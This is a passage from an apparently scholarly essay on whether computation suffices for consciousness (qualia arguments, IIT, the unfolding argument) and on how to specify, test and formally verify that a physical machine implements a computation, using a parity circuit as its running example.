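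4. A sudden change is implausible, because it would mean that replacing one neuron could extinguish a rich conscious life.
5. In a gradual change, somebody in the middle of the series might have only a faint pink experience while sincerely reporting a bright red one. This person would be rational and attentive, yet badly wrong about their own experience.
6. That is implausible too, so the robot has experiences.

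The dancing qualia argument addresses the remaining possibility that the robot's experiences differ from the person's, perhaps blue where the person's are red. If such differences exist, two systems somewhere in the series must have noticeably different experiences even though only a small part of the brain differs between them. Surgeons could install the chip version of that part alongside the original, with a switch between them. Each time someone flipped the switch, the person's experience would change from red to blue or back. But the organisation would not change, so the person would never notice. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, and concludes that the experiences must be the same.

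A sceptic can question why we should trust the reports of the person in the middle. Anyone who doubts the final robot's reports of experience already thinks that this organisation can produce false reports. The person in the middle makes the same reports, but as robotic parts replace human ones, the causes of those reports become more robotic, so the sceptic may reasonably expect the reports to become false gradually. Chalmers's argument depends on widespread error being less believable in a partly human case than in the robot, and some people will find it equally believable in both.

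van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, accuse the second argument of equivocation. The word "notice" certainly leaves room for it. Noticing a change could mean forming the belief that something has changed, which the fixed organisation rules out, or it could mean having experiences that differ from one moment to the next, which it doesn't.

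Mogensen also points out, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, that the principle could be true even if only systems made of neurons and similar cells can be conscious, because the laws of nature might prevent other materials from having the right organisation. In that case, the surgeons in premise 2 would never find a suitable chip.

*The Problem with Phi* uses these arguments against IIT, which implies that a brain-like electronic device would be conscious but an equivalent simulation on an ordinary computer would not. If surgeons gradually transferred the work of a person's neurons to one central computer, the person's reports would stay the same while, according to IIT, their consciousness faded away. Supporters of IIT can accept this result because they already hold that what a system does doesn't determine what it experiences, but they then lose the usual reason for believing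 what people report about themselves.

Chalmers's arguments do not cover all systems that behave alike. An enormous lookup table could give the same answers as a person without having anything like the person's fine-grained organisation, so no series of small replacements could turn one into the other while preserving that organisation.

### Parts that do nothing

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that consciousness cannot depend on computation at all. The argument uses three claims.

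1. If the right computation is enough for consciousness, then some program running on some input produces an experience in any machine that runs it.
2. To run a program, a machine must be able to respond correctly to other inputs as well. Going through the right sequence of states once is not enough.
3. Two systems that undergo the same physical activity over some period have the same experiences during it. Adding an object that does not interact with a system therefore makes no difference.

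Maudlin imagines two machines, Klara and Olympia. Klara runs the program. Olympia goes through the same sequence of states as Klara for one particular input, but uses a trivial mechanism that could not handle any other input. By the second claim, Olympia is not running the program. As *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* explains, Maudlin then places a copy of Klara beside each of Olympia's states, ready to take over if a different input arrives.

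The enlarged machine responds correctly to every input, so it now runs the program and should have the experience. But when the original input arrives, none of the copies moves. If someone jams the connections to them, the machine can no longer run the program, even though its activity is exactly the same. By the third claim, its experience cannot have changed, so the three claims contradict each other.

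A small version for parity would be a music box that plays 1, 0, 0, 1, with a backup parity circuit that takes over if the input is anything other than 1, 1, 0, 1. The circuit stays idle when the expected input arrives, but it is the only part of the box that can check parity.

The third claim is the easiest to reject. A circuit that is ready to take over is not inert, because it is connected to the music box and would act if the input changed. Its readiness is a physical fact even when nothing triggers it. IIT also has to reject the claim, since its table of transitions includes what would happen from states that the system never reaches. Rejecting the claim implies that jamming a part that was never going to move can change what someone experiences now, which many people find absurd. But anyone who cites inputs that never arrived to deny that Block's bucket computes parity has already accepted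 that possibilities that never occur matter to computation.

*Conscious Computations* replies that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. On this view, consciousness could depend on the steps a machine carries out, and Olympia and Klara carry out different steps.

A stricter definition of implementation is of limited help against Maudlin's argument. Klein observes in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that Maudlin does not need the triviality claim that any complex object implements any FSA. Maudlin assumes that computation requires the appropriate counterfactuals, and the contradiction comes from that requirement. Dropping the requirement would remove the contradiction, but then a mere recording of a run would count as running the program, which brings back the triviality problem of Putnam's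 rock.

### Unfolding a recurrent brain

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) raises a different objection to causal-structure theories, which explain consciousness by how a system's parts interact. Besides IIT, the paper discusses recurrent processing theory, according to which vision becomes conscious only when later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. The argument has four premises.

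1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in this field depend on people's reports of their experiences.
2. For any recurrent system (one with feedback) there are feed-forward systems with the same input-output function, and the reverse is also true.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function, unless it measures brain activity or other internal workings.
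4. Brain activity cannot serve as an indicator of consciousness from the start, because how the brain produces consciousness is what researchers want to find out.

A causal-structure theory is false if it allows that the feed-forward versions can be conscious, and outside science if it rules this out, because nothing observable supports ruling it out.

The three XOR gates that report the parity of four inputs are a small example of unfolding, because they replace repeated use of one gate with several gates in a row. Doerig and colleagues also cite networks that play Atari games at a superhuman level, which other researchers built with and without recurrence. They then imagine surgeons replacing the part of the brain that processes sound with a feed-forward implant that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The patient would still praise the sound of the rain, and every experiment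 on hearing would give the same results as before.

Unfolding also works in reverse. An engineer can make a feed-forward network's Φ arbitrarily high without changing its outputs, by inserting a device with very high Φ and adding layers that cancel the device's effect. A similar construction could produce a network that reports seeing a cat but, according to IIT, is smelling ham.

The parity circuit shows that Premise 2 holds only for a limited time or a limited number of inputs. That is enough for any actual experiment, since every experiment is finite. *Time consciousness* identifies a deeper assumption in the argument, which is that a system receives an input at one moment and gives an output at a later one. Someone who thinks experience unfolds continuously may not accept that this description contains everything relevant to experience.

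The argument depends mostly on premise 4, because without it a researcher could open the two systems, find feedback in only one, and treat that as evidence. The premise also extends the argument well beyond IIT, including to global workspace theory, which explains consciousness by the broadcasting of information to many parts of the brain. Doerig and colleagues exempt that theory because a feed-forward network can broadcast too, but a large enough lookup table could give the same reports for the length of any experiment without broadcasting anything. If reports are the only evidence, they cannot show that broadcasting matters either. Kleiner and Hoel develop a general argument of this kind in *Falsification and consciousness* by asking what happens to a theory's predictions when one system replaces another that yields the same observations.

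According to *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), IIT's defenders consider it fair to use what we know about the inside of a human when comparing one with a sealed box, and they accuse Doerig and colleagues of assuming functionalism from the start. *When philosophical nuance matters* suggests that the two sides may be closer than they think, because a causal-structure theory could be a functionalist theory at a finer level of detail.

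Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that IIT undermines itself. If IIT is true, a system's experiences have no reliable connection with its reports. But the theory's starting points are claims that people make about their own experience. If people could make the same claims whatever they experienced, those claims are poor grounds for a theory.

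This reply is strong against someone who defends IIT by introspection alone. A more modest defence treats the theory as an extrapolation from the people whose reports scientists have tested. They all have recurrent brains, and their reports may be a good guide to their experiences. Marshall and colleagues say that confidence about machines should depend on how well the theory does in humans. But a theory that says only that feedback accompanies consciousness in humans could fit the human results just as well, so those results would not show that a feed-forward brain has no experiences.

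### How much of the system has to match

Bisimilar systems that are not isomorphic have different implications for minds under different definitions of implementation. On Scheutz's definition, with only outputs observable, the parity circuit and the four-state counter perform the same computation, so if that computation is sufficient for a mind, both have that mind. On Chalmers's definition, the counter circuit implements the parity machine, but the parity circuit does not implement the counter. Both circuits therefore have any mind that implementing the parity machine is sufficient for, but the parity circuit may lack a mind that implementing the counter is sufficient for.

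Scheutz left the consequences for functionalism open. They depend on which causal roles define a mental state. If a state's role consists only of its effects on behaviour, now or later, then C0 and C2 have the same role, since no future input can reveal which one the counter is in. If the role also includes effects on other internal states, the two differ, because C0 leads to C1 and C2 leads to C3. A functionalist who wants to say that a person and an unfolded copy have different minds must include these internal effects in the role.

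Causal-structure theories can treat bisimilar systems differently, and IIT can treat even isomorphic FSAs differently, as the two tollbooths show. Such theories can therefore easily distinguish a person from a lookup table. But they must explain why a difference that never appears in anything a person says or does should be a difference in that person's mind.

### Could a digital computer be conscious?

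The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* sets out three positions on machine consciousness. Computational functionalism holds that the right computation is enough for consciousness. Biological naturalism holds that consciousness requires a living substrate, and integrated information theory (IIT) holds that it requires properties that are neither computational nor specifically biological. According to the article, conventional systems seem able to implement the features that global workspace theory emphasises, such as mechanisms that select and distribute information. If that theory is right and computation is enough, conscious AI might not need a new kind of hardware.

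The best argument that a computer could have a mind, and not just simulate one, starts from cases where simulating something produces the thing itself. A simulated calculator really adds, for example, although a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Chalmers thinks minds are like addition in this respect because they depend only on organisation. A detailed simulation of a brain could have the same organisation if its stored values changed one another in the same pattern as the brain's neurons do.

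In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that consciousness depends on our being living organisms, and challenges the assumption that computation is enough. A defender of this view can point out that neurons pass signals but also use energy, release chemicals and repair themselves, and that the brain's program is hard to separate from the tissue that runs it. If experience depends on some of these other activities, a simulation that reproduces only the signals leaves out something experience requires.

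A functionalist can reply with the fading qualia argument. If a chip had every effect on its neighbours that the neuron it replaced had, including the chemical ones, the person would go on reporting the same experiences. The biological naturalist can answer that such a chip would have to release real chemicals, so it would not be purely digital. The functionalist then has to show that the chemistry matters only through the signals it affects, which is still unsettled.

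*Does neural computation feel like something?* raises another difficulty for computational functionalism. Brains compute the location of sounds, the depth of surfaces and much else, but only some levels of this processing are conscious. Computational functionalism does not by itself explain what distinguishes the computations that feel like something from the rest, so a functionalist needs a further theory that does, such as global workspace theory.

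IIT's supporters reach a negative but limited conclusion by a different argument. Marshall and colleagues say that performing functions, however complex, does not make a computer conscious, but they leave for further study whether its physical causal structure might. On this view, an investigator has to examine the chip rather than the diagram of the neural network running on it. The same AI model could be part of a conscious system on brain-like hardware but not on an ordinary processor, even if it wrote the same text on both.

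Nobody can directly examine a real chip in this way. The full transition table for 300 on-off units has about 10⁹⁰ rows, more than the usual estimate for atoms in the observable universe, and a modern processor has billions of transistors. Findlay and colleagues worked with small systems, so extending their result to an actual computer depends on general arguments about how computers are built.

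## One physical system, several computations

Circuits with different parts can give the same reports, and a single circuit can implement several computations at once. Philosophers call the latter the indeterminacy of computation. It matters for verification because the question of whether a machine runs the right computation has no answer until someone specifies how to read the machine's states.

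### AND and OR in the same gate

The standard example is a gate that computes AND or OR depending on which of its two voltages stands for 1. The first three columns below give the voltages from Wiggershaus's *Towards a Unified Theory of Implementation*, and the other two translate them into digits under two encodings.

| Input A | Input B | Output | 5 V is 1, 0 V is 0 | 0 V is 1, 5 V is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
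| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The first encoding gives the truth table for AND, and the second gives the truth table for OR. Both encodings satisfy Chalmers's conditions equally well, because the gate makes all four transitions reliably under either one.

The parity circuit can also be read as performing two different computations in the same way. If we swap 0 and 1 throughout, it outputs 1 whenever it has received an even number of 0s. The inputs 1, 1, 0, 1 become 0, 0, 1, 0, and the outputs 1, 0, 0, 1 become 0, 1, 1, 0.

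One could reasonably describe AND and OR as one structure with two sets of names, rather than two computations, because swapping the names turns each into the other. But this description does not cover cases where the two encodings group the voltages differently.

### Different groupings of the same voltages

In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) describes a gate whose voltages fall into three ranges: low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6 volts) and high (7–10 volts). The gate gives a high output if exactly one input is high, a low output if both inputs are low, and a medium output otherwise. If only high counts as 1, it is an XOR gate. If medium and high both count as 1, it is an OR gate.

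Suppose the engineer builds a parity circuit from this gate by storing its output and feeding it back as one of the inputs. The stored voltage starts low, and the other input receives high, high, low, high.

| Input | (start) | high | high | low | high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored voltage | low | high | medium | medium | high |
| If only high is 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| If medium and high are 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

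The third row is the parity machine. The fourth is a different two-state machine, which indicates whether any 1 has arrived yet. The encodings differ only in how they treat medium voltages, so the inputs are 1, 1, 0, 1 under both.

Both descriptions pass the tests that exclude Putnam's rock. The circuit makes the right transition from any voltage the engineer might set by hand, and each group consists of neighbouring voltages. Anderson and Piccinini's information requirement might still exclude both descriptions. The parity machine does not distinguish a low voltage, which means that no 1 has ever arrived, from a medium one, which means that some have. The other machine does not distinguish medium from high. If the requirement does exclude both, the circuit implements only a machine with three states.

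Larger devices can also have two descriptions. Another of Shagrir's gates gives a high output if both inputs are high, a low output if both are low, and a medium output otherwise. It is an AND gate under the first encoding and an OR gate under the second. If both gates receive the same two inputs, then under the first encoding they add two binary digits, with the AND gate supplying the carry. Under the second encoding, both are OR gates and always output the same digit.

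### Two minds in one machine

In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir uses such gates to argue against computational sufficiency. Suppose that implementing some very complex automaton is enough for a mind. This automaton could be built from three-level gates, chosen so that the same machine, under a second encoding, implements another automaton with as many gates and as much memory. If implementing the second automaton is also enough for a mind, the machine has two minds.

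The system might even have two minds of the same kind. Shagrir describes a gate that is AND under both encodings. When both inputs are medium, the output is medium, which is 0 and 0 giving 0 under one encoding and 1 and 1 giving 1 under the other. A machine made of such gates could run one automaton in two different states at once, so that one mind sees a wholly red ball while the other sees a wholly blue one.

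Chalmers accepted in 1996 that one piece of matter can have more than one mind, without finding this troubling. A powerful future computer might run two AI programs at once, for example. That comparison makes the result sound more ordinary than it is, because the two programs would have their own data, whereas Shagrir's two minds share every gate and voltage. Shagrir adds that the extra mind would be deluded and have no effect on anything. A supporter of computational sufficiency could avoid the extra minds by saying only the most detailed automaton counts. Shagrir calls this ad hoc, since people would then lack minds if some of their neurons turned out to have three stable levels instead of two.

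However, the construction does not work for every gate. No three-level gate can be an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, under both encodings. A medium input counts as 0 under the first encoding, so the output must be high, but it counts as 1 under the second, so the output must be low. A gate that Shagrir presents as both XOR and NAND fails for the same reason when one input is high and the other medium. (The 2022 book pairs XOR with OR instead.) Ordinary computers depend on inversion, so implementing two whole minds in one system would probably require more complex encodings. Four voltages could stand for two independent digits, but one of the digits would then group voltages that are not adjacent, and Chalmers could reject that as unnatural. His readiness to accept two minds matters only if someone can get around this limit.

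### Task, mechanism and purpose

In practice, people usually treat a device as computing one thing. Suppose the three-level parity circuit controls a corridor lamp that lights only at high voltage, and each press of a button sends in a 1. Successive presses turn the lamp on and off, so people would call the circuit a parity machine. Now suppose the engineer moves it to a burglar alarm, where a 1 means that a window has opened and a siren sounds at medium or high voltage. Its output now indicates whether any window has opened, although nothing inside the circuit has changed.

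Shagrir concludes that the task determines which computation the system performs by determining what its states represent. In the corridor, low and medium both represent an even number of presses, while in the alarm, medium and high both represent a break-in. A change in what the states represent doesn't always change the computation. If the button and lamp controlled a fan, the states would be grouped in the same way, so the computation would stay the same.

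Piccinini instead selects the computation by how the device interacts with the things around it, such as a keyboard and display, or sense organs and muscles. This gives the same answers for the lamp and the siren, with the advantage that an investigator can measure the voltage at which each responds. But the surroundings can be ambiguous too. In an example from Shagrir, an arm stays still at low voltage, moves a little at medium voltage and moves a lot at high voltage. Whether medium voltage counts as 1 then depends on whether a slight movement counts as moving. This approach also gives up computational sufficiency, because the automaton alone would no longer be enough for a mind.

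Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Joe Dewhurst deny that anyone has to choose between "AND" and "parity". They hold that the circuit's real computational structure is the more basic one with three levels, and that people add the other descriptions for their own purposes. Shagrir objects that if a factory made a batch of sensors that all do their job by the same two-valued method, we would still say that they all compute the same thing, even if some turned out to respond to a third voltage that plays no part in the job. Coelho Mollo accepts that the sensors compute different things, because those with three levels can do more. Both are right about something, and an engineer can record both what the sensor could compute and what this product uses it for.

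For Wiggershaus, what a device computes depends on its users, who decide which physical quantities matter, encode the inputs, decode the outputs and say what the device is for. This fits the engineer's circuit well. Once people have agreed on an encoding, experiments can still determine what the circuit computes, as with Curtis-Trudel's labelling schemes. The account works poorly for brains because they have no users, so anyone who thinks that brains compute one thing and not another needs to appeal to the brain's task or surroundings.

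### Machines that break down

Suppose the parity circuit overheats at its ten-thousandth input and its output stays at 1 from then on. Most people would say that it computes parity and has broken. Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that nothing in a machine makes this kind of description correct. Someone could equally say that the circuit is working perfectly and computes a different function, which matches parity for the first 9,999 inputs and is always 1 afterwards.

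The natural answer, that the circuit would have continued to report parity if it had not malfunctioned, assumes that we already know which function the circuit is supposed to compute, because a malfunction is a departure from that function. We could identify the function from the designer's intentions, but then we would be relying on more than the machine itself.

Chalmers replies that a system implements a computation at a particular time. The circuit satisfied the four conditionals in the parity table, and so implemented the parity machine, until it overheated. This description doesn't rely on the notion of malfunction, and a breakdown next week doesn't affect what the circuit implements today. The table's shortness also helps, because Kripke's rival function differs from parity only far into the sequence of inputs, while each of the table's four entries applies whenever its state and input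 occur, however many inputs came before.

This seems to me a good answer to the question of what the circuit is doing now.

It leaves open what counts as computing correctly. A circuit that misses one pulse in a million could be described as a parity machine that makes occasional errors, or as a flawless machine whose transition table contains probabilities. Even a claim about the present has to exclude extraordinary conditions, such as the strong magnetic field in Scheutz's example. Wiggershaus argues that people can judge a machine correct or faulty only against a specification they have given it, and that the same physical process can count as correct or as an error depending on how much inaccuracy they allow.

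### When two programs are the same algorithm

Even if everyone agrees on the encoding, they may disagree about whether a machine runs a given algorithm. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses a computer that outputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. It might be computing

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n.

The computer might instead compute the same product and then add 2n − n rather than n. The two procedures are weakly equivalent, meaning they give the same output for every input, so outputs alone could not show which one the computer uses. They are not strongly equivalent, because that also requires their intermediate states and transitions to match.

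Weak and strong equivalence are two of many possible standards. Yanofsky notes that the strictest standard counts every program as its own algorithm, while the loosest counts all programs that compute the same function as the same algorithm. Blass and colleagues reject any single standard, and one of their reasons comes from sorting exam papers.

Suppose a teacher alphabetizes 64 papers by dividing them into equal stacks, sorting each stack by inserting one paper at a time into its place, and then merging the sorted stacks in pairs. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, because the teacher only merges, and insertion sort if one stack holds all 64, because the teacher only inserts. Some people would call each doubling of the stack size a minor detail that leaves the algorithm the same. But under a precise standard, if A is the same algorithm as B, and B is the same as C, then A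 must be the same as C. Six doublings lead from mergesort to insertion sort, so the two would have to be the same algorithm, which almost nobody believes.

Whether two procedures count as the same algorithm also depends on the purpose of the person comparing them. Suppose one program's output is the input to a second program. A computer can store the whole intermediate result, which is fast but may take a lot of memory, or it can rerun the first program each time the second needs another character, which saves memory but takes much longer. Blass and colleagues point out that someone with strict limits on time or memory has to treat these as different algorithms, while someone with a fast enough machine may regard the difference as an implementation detail.

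People can still verify that a running system implements an algorithm. Many precise standards are available, including bisimulation with a stated set of observable states. People have to pick one that suits their purpose before testing, because otherwise they can choose whichever standard the machine happens to meet.

### What a specification has to fix

A claim that a machine implements a computation is definite enough to verify only if the specification settles five things.

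| What to fix | What stays unclear otherwise |
|---|---|
| Encoding: which physical states count as which values | whether the three-level circuit reports parity or the arrival of any 1 |
| Level of detail: the function, the algorithm, the automaton or its separate parts | whether Euclid's two procedures count as the same |
| Observable states: which internal states have to match | whether a two-state parity circuit counts as a four-state counter |
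| Time span: when the claim applies, and when to read each state | whether a circuit that overheated yesterday is a parity machine |
| Tolerated error: how often the machine may go wrong, and in what conditions | whether a circuit that misses one pulse in a million passes |

The last item needs care because a small error in one step can have large effects later. If a parity circuit misses one pulse, all its later reports are wrong until it misses another. After many millions of pulses, a circuit that misses one in a million will give the wrong report about half the time. The specification must therefore make clear whether its limit applies to each transition or to each report.

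## Testing and proving that a machine meets its specification

Suppose an engineer's specification settles all five points. It requires the parity machine, read after every pulse, with no errors at room temperature. A supplier delivers a sealed box. The engineer can send in 0s and 1s and compare the outputs with the table, but how much this test shows depends on what the engineer already knows about the inside of the box.

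### A box with a hidden counter

The box could contain a parity circuit and a 40-bit counter that advances at every input. After 2⁴⁰ inputs, about 1.1 trillion, the counter would set a latch that inverts every later output. At a million inputs a second this would take almost 13 days, so an engineer who tested the box for a week would see only correct outputs. The counter and latch add only 41 memory cells to the one that stores the parity. But they give the box about 2.2 trillion distinguishable states, because any two counts differ in how many inputs remain before the inversion.

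Edward Moore proved in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) that no finite experiment can distinguish a machine from every other machine that behaves differently. If the longest input sequence in the experiment has L inputs, some other machine gives the same outputs for the first L inputs and different ones later. A longer experiment can rule out that machine, but others remain.

Kripke's overheating circuit also eventually stops computing parity, but the hidden counter is a more ordinary problem. The box is wired as a different machine from the first day, and the tests don't reveal the difference.

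The engineer could settle for a statistical claim. If every pulse has the same independent chance of error, about three million pulses without an error give 95 per cent confidence that this chance is below one in a million. A machine with the hidden counter violates the assumption, because its chance of error is zero for the first 2⁴⁰ inputs and one after that.

### Chow's test set

Testing can give a conclusive answer if the engineer knows an upper limit on the device's number of states and can restart it before each test. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) describes a method for this, now called the W-method. Chow used it to check a known design against an unknown correct version. Engineers can also use it to check an unknown device against a known specification, since the theorem only gives conditions under which two machines are equivalent.

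The method uses two sets of input sequences. The transition cover P contains sequences that reach every state of the known machine and then try every input from it. For the parity machine, P = {empty, 0, 1, 10, 11}. The empty sequence reaches Even and 1 reaches Odd, and the others add a 0 or a 1 to these. The characterization set W contains sequences that reveal which state the machine is in. Here the input 0 is enough, because the machine outputs 0 from Even and 1 from Odd.

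If the box has at most two states, the engineer follows each sequence in P with a 0. That gives 0, 00, 10, 100 and 110. Since 0 and 10 are the beginnings of longer sequences, the three remaining tests are 00, 100 and 110.

| Inputs | Correct outputs | What the last output checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | a 0 in Even leaves the machine in Even |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | a 0 in Odd leaves it in Odd |
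| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | a 1 in Odd takes it back to Even |

These eight inputs are enough to show whether any two-state box meets the specification. The last input of each test is needed because a device can give the right output and still go to the wrong state, which Chow calls a transfer error. Suppose a faulty box correctly outputs 0 when a 1 arrives in Odd, but stays in Odd. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 uses every transition in the parity table once, and the faulty box passes it. The box fails the third test above, where it outputs 1, 0, 1. Testers often aim to exercise every branch of a program at least once, and Chow shows that this method catches all wrong outputs but can miss transfer errors.

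If the box may have more states than the specification, the engineer has to try every possible string of extra inputs between P and W. With n states in the known machine and at most m in the other, W is replaced by

Z = W ∪ X·W ∪ … ∪ Xᵐ⁻ⁿ·W,

where X is the set of inputs and Xᵏ·W means any k inputs followed by a sequence from W. The proof resembles partition refinement. A box that has passed the basic tests must have at least n groups of states that respond differently to W. If any group still contains states that behave differently, trying one more input before W splits off at least one more group. After m − n extra inputs, nothing remains to split.

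For the parity machine, each extra state doubles the number of tests.

| Extra states allowed | Tests | Total inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 22 |
| 2 | 12 | 56 |
| 10 | 3,072 | 38,912 |
| 20 | 3,145,728 | 71,303,168 |

A cleverer method could shorten the list, but not by enough to matter for large numbers. For example, a box could work like a combination lock, reporting parity correctly unless the first 18 inputs after a restart match a secret sequence, and then inverting every later answer. Twenty extra states are enough to build it. There are 262,144 possible secrets, and the tester can try only one per restart. The textbook chapter *Test Generation from Finite State Models* covers a later refinement, the Wp method, which saves work by using only some of the sequences in W after some of the tests. The parity machine has just one sequence in W, so the Wp method saves no work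 here.

Chow tried the method with pencil and paper on three designs. A graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs needed about 400 tests of around four inputs each, which exposed eight errors. A process-control module with five states needed 48 tests, one of which revealed an error that tests covering every branch, or even every pair of successive branches, could have missed. The third design, for telephone switching, had 23 states and seven extra binary variables. Chow had to split it and simplify the larger part to 11 states to make the method manageable. Only a few of the resulting 135 tests had been checked when the paper appeared.

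The W-method's guarantee depends on the limit m. Chow says that estimating m takes human judgement, and assumes that there are no hidden counters. An engineer who inspects the circuit can calculate a limit instead, because a circuit with b two-valued memory cells has at most 2ᵇ states. If there is one cell, three tests are enough. If there are 42, the W-method would require a number of tests with more than a trillion digits, but the engineer will at least wonder what the cells are for. Counting cells misses anything that the circuit diagram omits, such as a part that slowly heats up and later fails.

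Passing the tests shows only that the box behaves like the parity machine. The four-state counter passes all three basic tests and would pass any others. This is consistent with Chow's theorem, because its limit on the number of states applies after partition refinement, which reduces the counter to two states. A complete test set therefore establishes bisimulation with respect to outputs alone. To find out whether the box also stores the counter's high digit, an engineer has to measure that digit or disturb it.

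### Fetzer's argument

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which no test set can do. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare wrote that a program's text is in principle enough to deduce its properties and the consequences of running it in any given environment. Program verification, the attempt to carry out such deductions, grew from this idea.

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked program verification in 1979 on social grounds. Mathematicians trust a theorem after many colleagues have read and used its proof, but hardly anyone wants to read a long, dull proof about somebody's program. The philosopher James Fetzer thought they had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. His article *Program verification* (1988) argues that the project confuses algorithms with running programs. People can reason with certainty about an algorithm because it is a logical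 structure, but a program running on a machine is a causal process, and they can learn what it does only from experience, which never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

The article caused an uproar. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, said that Fetzer had misrepresented the field by claiming that it promised an absolute guarantee. The logician Jon Barwise reviewed the more thoughtful replies in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). Barwise reports that William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young argued that the gap between mathematics and machine almost vanishes if the analysis goes down to individual logic gates. They admitted that a physical AND gate doesn't always behave like the Boolean function, but said that anyone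 who denies that the two are usefully related would have to give up physics as well. John Dobson and Brian Randell said that a correctness proof gives evidence that a program will run properly but doesn't make it do so, and that it shows only that certain kinds of error cannot occur.

These replies mostly concede Fetzer's main point, and none claims that mathematics alone can establish what a chip will do. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a quicker refutation. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program provably meets it, so verification is possible. This refutes the claim as literally worded, but it is little help to an engineer whose specification constrains outputs.

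Barwise thought that both sides tended to confuse a mathematical model with the thing it models. Theorems about a program are about the model, and they apply to the machine to the extent that the model fits, just as theorems about orbits apply to satellites. The mathematician Richard Dudley, in a letter that Barwise printed, made the same comparison and added that nobody would call a prediction of a satellite's position a proof. He also noticed that Barwise had dropped the words "in any given environment" from Hoare's sentence. Barwise answered that the words were ambiguous, since "environment" could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

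Fetzer later insisted that he had always allowed for program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. On that reading, little remains in dispute except how well the models fit. Barwise says that a good model's crucial features must be isomorphic to those of the physical thing, at least in normal circumstances. This is very close to Chalmers's condition for implementation. Every correctness proof for a real machine therefore assumes an implementation claim, usually that the processor works as its manual describes.

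Some verifiers stated the condition openly. A paper that shares Fetzer's title, *Program Verification*, quotes the claim made for a system that checks Fortran programs. The claim is that any program the system accepts will finish without errors and produce results of the specified kind, provided it runs on a processor that meets the official Fortran standard and certain limits on arithmetic accuracy. In practice, people leave most such conditions unstated. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, points out that programmers normally ignore possible compiler faults, overheating and melted components, and that people who verify a security design usually assume unbreakable encryption. Paulson thinks someone has to deal with each of these assumptions, though not necessarily by proof.

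There is also a gap between the specification and what people wanted. In October 1960 the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a missile attack when the moon rose, because its designers had not allowed for echoes from the moon. A proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the false alarm. Barwise considered this gap the harder one to close, since closing it requires modeling the system's surroundings and users, and people are much harder to model than processors.

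### Proofs that go down through the layers

Bevier and colleagues tried to push the unproved assumption down to the lowest level they could. Suppose the engineer writes the parity machine as a program that repeats four instructions: read an input x, replace the stored bit b with b XOR x, output b, and jump back to the start. One step of the parity table takes four steps of the program, so the states do not match one to one. The engineer therefore pairs Even with every processor state in which b is 0 and the first instruction comes next, and pairs Odd with the corresponding states in which b is 1. The proof shows that, from any such pair, one step of the table and four instructions give the same output and lead to another pair.

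A further proof can relate each instruction to several ticks of the processor's clock. Wiggershaus reports Giuseppe Primiero's objection that an account of correctness for neighbouring layers may not give correctness from top to bottom. These proofs avoid that problem if the bottom formal description in one is exactly the top one in the next, because the two pairings then combine into a single pairing from the table to the circuit design. In practice, much of the work is making the descriptions agree.

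Early examples were small. *Proving the correctness of a virtual machine by a bisimulation* (Rittri, 1988) used a two-way relation on a virtual machine, a program that executes instructions as a processor would. For compilers, which translate programs into a lower-level language, people often prove only that the translated program can match every step of the original. If the translated program is deterministic, the proof also guarantees that it does nothing else.

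The best-known result is CompCert, a compiler for the language C that Xavier Leroy described in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009). Its correctness theorem guarantees that any translation it produces behaves in one of the ways the original program allows. The theorem covers only programs that avoid operations C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. It also allows CompCert to fail to translate a program, so a compiler that translated nothing would satisfy it too. In 2009 the development consisted of 42,000 lines in Coq, a proof assistant that checks each step mechanically, and had taken about three person-years. Roughly three-quarters of the lines were proof.

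Mechanical checking addresses much of DeMillo and colleagues' complaint, because nobody has to read the tedious parts of the proof. People still have to read the theorem and the definitions of the two languages, since a proof assistant cannot check whether these match what everyone intended.

In the theorem, "behaves" covers a program's exchanges with the outside world and whether it finishes, but not its running time or internal variables. If the engineer writes the four-state counter in C and prints only the low digit, a compiler may delete the high digit because it never affects what is printed. The theorem would still be true, but the machine code would be a parity machine, and someone who had verified the source code and the compiler would be wrong to conclude that the running program counts to four.

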